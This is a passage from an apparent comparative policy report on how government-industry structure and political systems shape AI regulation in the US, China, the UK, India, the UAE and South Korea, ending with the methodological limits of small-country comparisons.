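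On this account, the United States started by leaving technology mostly to the market, while China started with central control. The United States now uses AI policy to pursue national security aims, but the constitution limits what the federal government can order the states to do. States and companies therefore carry out many of those aims, and they do so inconsistently. China has let local governments experiment, often with private companies' support, while the central government decides which experiments to spread.

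Companies gain power in both systems because governments need them. They supply the technology, control access to it and profit from it. They can also play jurisdictions against each other, since cities and states want their investment. Wu calls the result "techno-federalism", a division of power among central government, local government and industry. Nobody designed it, and it is often unclear who is responsible for what.

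Wu treats software, hardware and infrastructure as separate layers. In software, both governments leave developers and platforms considerable autonomy, and some local authorities treat company policies and industry standards as part of the legal framework. Central governments have traditionally controlled hardware more tightly, but global supply chains let companies exploit differences between national rules. As a result, the same firms become both targets and enforcers of security policy. Infrastructure is even more fragmented, because each data centre needs local land, permits and power.

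Much of the evidence from 2026 supports the claim about co-regulation. American companies got the federal review window shortened and then signed an accord under which they police themselves. Chinese companies helped shape the draft export catalogue, and their cities pay them to file models. Cloud providers and app stores enforce rules in both countries.

The claim about fragmentation fits 2026 less well, at least for the most capable models. The US government stopped Anthropic's models with one letter and set up a task force to challenge California's AI laws. The Chinese government put the export of the country's largest models under two central ministries. On this evidence, both national governments are taking more control of the most capable models and leaving the rest to local governments and companies.

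Similar procedures can also serve different purposes. Industry helps run China's content tests, but it cannot drop the ban on inciting people to overthrow the state. Companies advise both the US and Chinese governments but depend on them to different degrees. Anthropic fought the Defense Department in court, whereas Alibaba paid its record fine.

Even if Wu is right, the argument does not favour structure over political system as the explanation. Industry would have become a co-regulator in both countries, even though they differ in how concentrated their ecosystems are and in whether they hold elections. The more likely cause would be something the two countries share, such as officials' dependence on companies for technical knowledge, or the rivalry between them.

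### When rules create the structure

As Peltzman's account of regulation suggests, rules can also shape structure. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, measured this effect with the same kind of concentration index that this report uses for AI developers. They tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 websites used before and after the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018. Within a week, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

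Requiring a licence to release AI models would probably favour large developers in the same way. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reports that South Korean start-ups feared this effect when the AI Basic Act took effect. Their complaint is weak evidence, since the law's heavier duties applied to almost nobody at the time. India's ministry dropped its rule because of a similar complaint.

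Governments can also build large firms deliberately. In 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, South Korea's government pressed LG to sell its memory-chip business to Hyundai, as part of a programme of swaps between business groups meant to reduce overcapacity and debt. The combined company later became SK hynix, now one of the main suppliers of memory for AI chips. Having fewer companies also makes them easier for a government to instruct, and the frontier AI project could have the same effect, intended or not.

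In the Emirates, the rulers created the developers, so the political system produced the structure. Comparing only countries with the same structure would hide part of the political system's effect. Dates can help separate cause from effect. South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, six months before the model contest began, so the contest cannot explain why the law is so mild. The country's business groups might explain it, since they are decades older than the law.

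### How the four cases fit

The United Kingdom fits the structural account fairly well. Its government has few domestically owned developers to command, so it bargains for access and offers expertise in return. India's approach to intermediaries also fits, but India backed away from requiring prior permission while China succeeded in requiring it, which suggests that politics and administrative capacity matter too.

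The Emirates fit the structural explanation on coverage, since the state can give orders to nearly all the country's leading developers. But the political explanation predicts the same coverage, because the government that owns the developers is also unelected, so the case cannot separate the two. The developers' uneven record on safety frameworks is evidence against any simple claim that state ownership changes how they behave.

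South Korea fits the structural explanation worst. With so few developers, a compute threshold should have covered the firms doing most of the risky work, but it covered none. Officials chose a general statute even though they could have negotiated terms directly with five companies. The light fines and the close ties between companies and ministries do match what Olson and Stigler would predict. If South Korea funds a single frontier developer in 2027, it may provide the best test so far, because the structure of its AI ecosystem would change while its political system stayed the same.

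Four countries are too few to show whether structure or political system explains the differences, and so are six, with the United States and China included. Reach plausibly also depends on market size, dependence on foreign technology and distance from the frontier. With the constant a, these five influences give six unknowns, and each country provides one equation. Unless the influences overlap exactly, some set of values would fit all six countries perfectly even if the theory were wrong.
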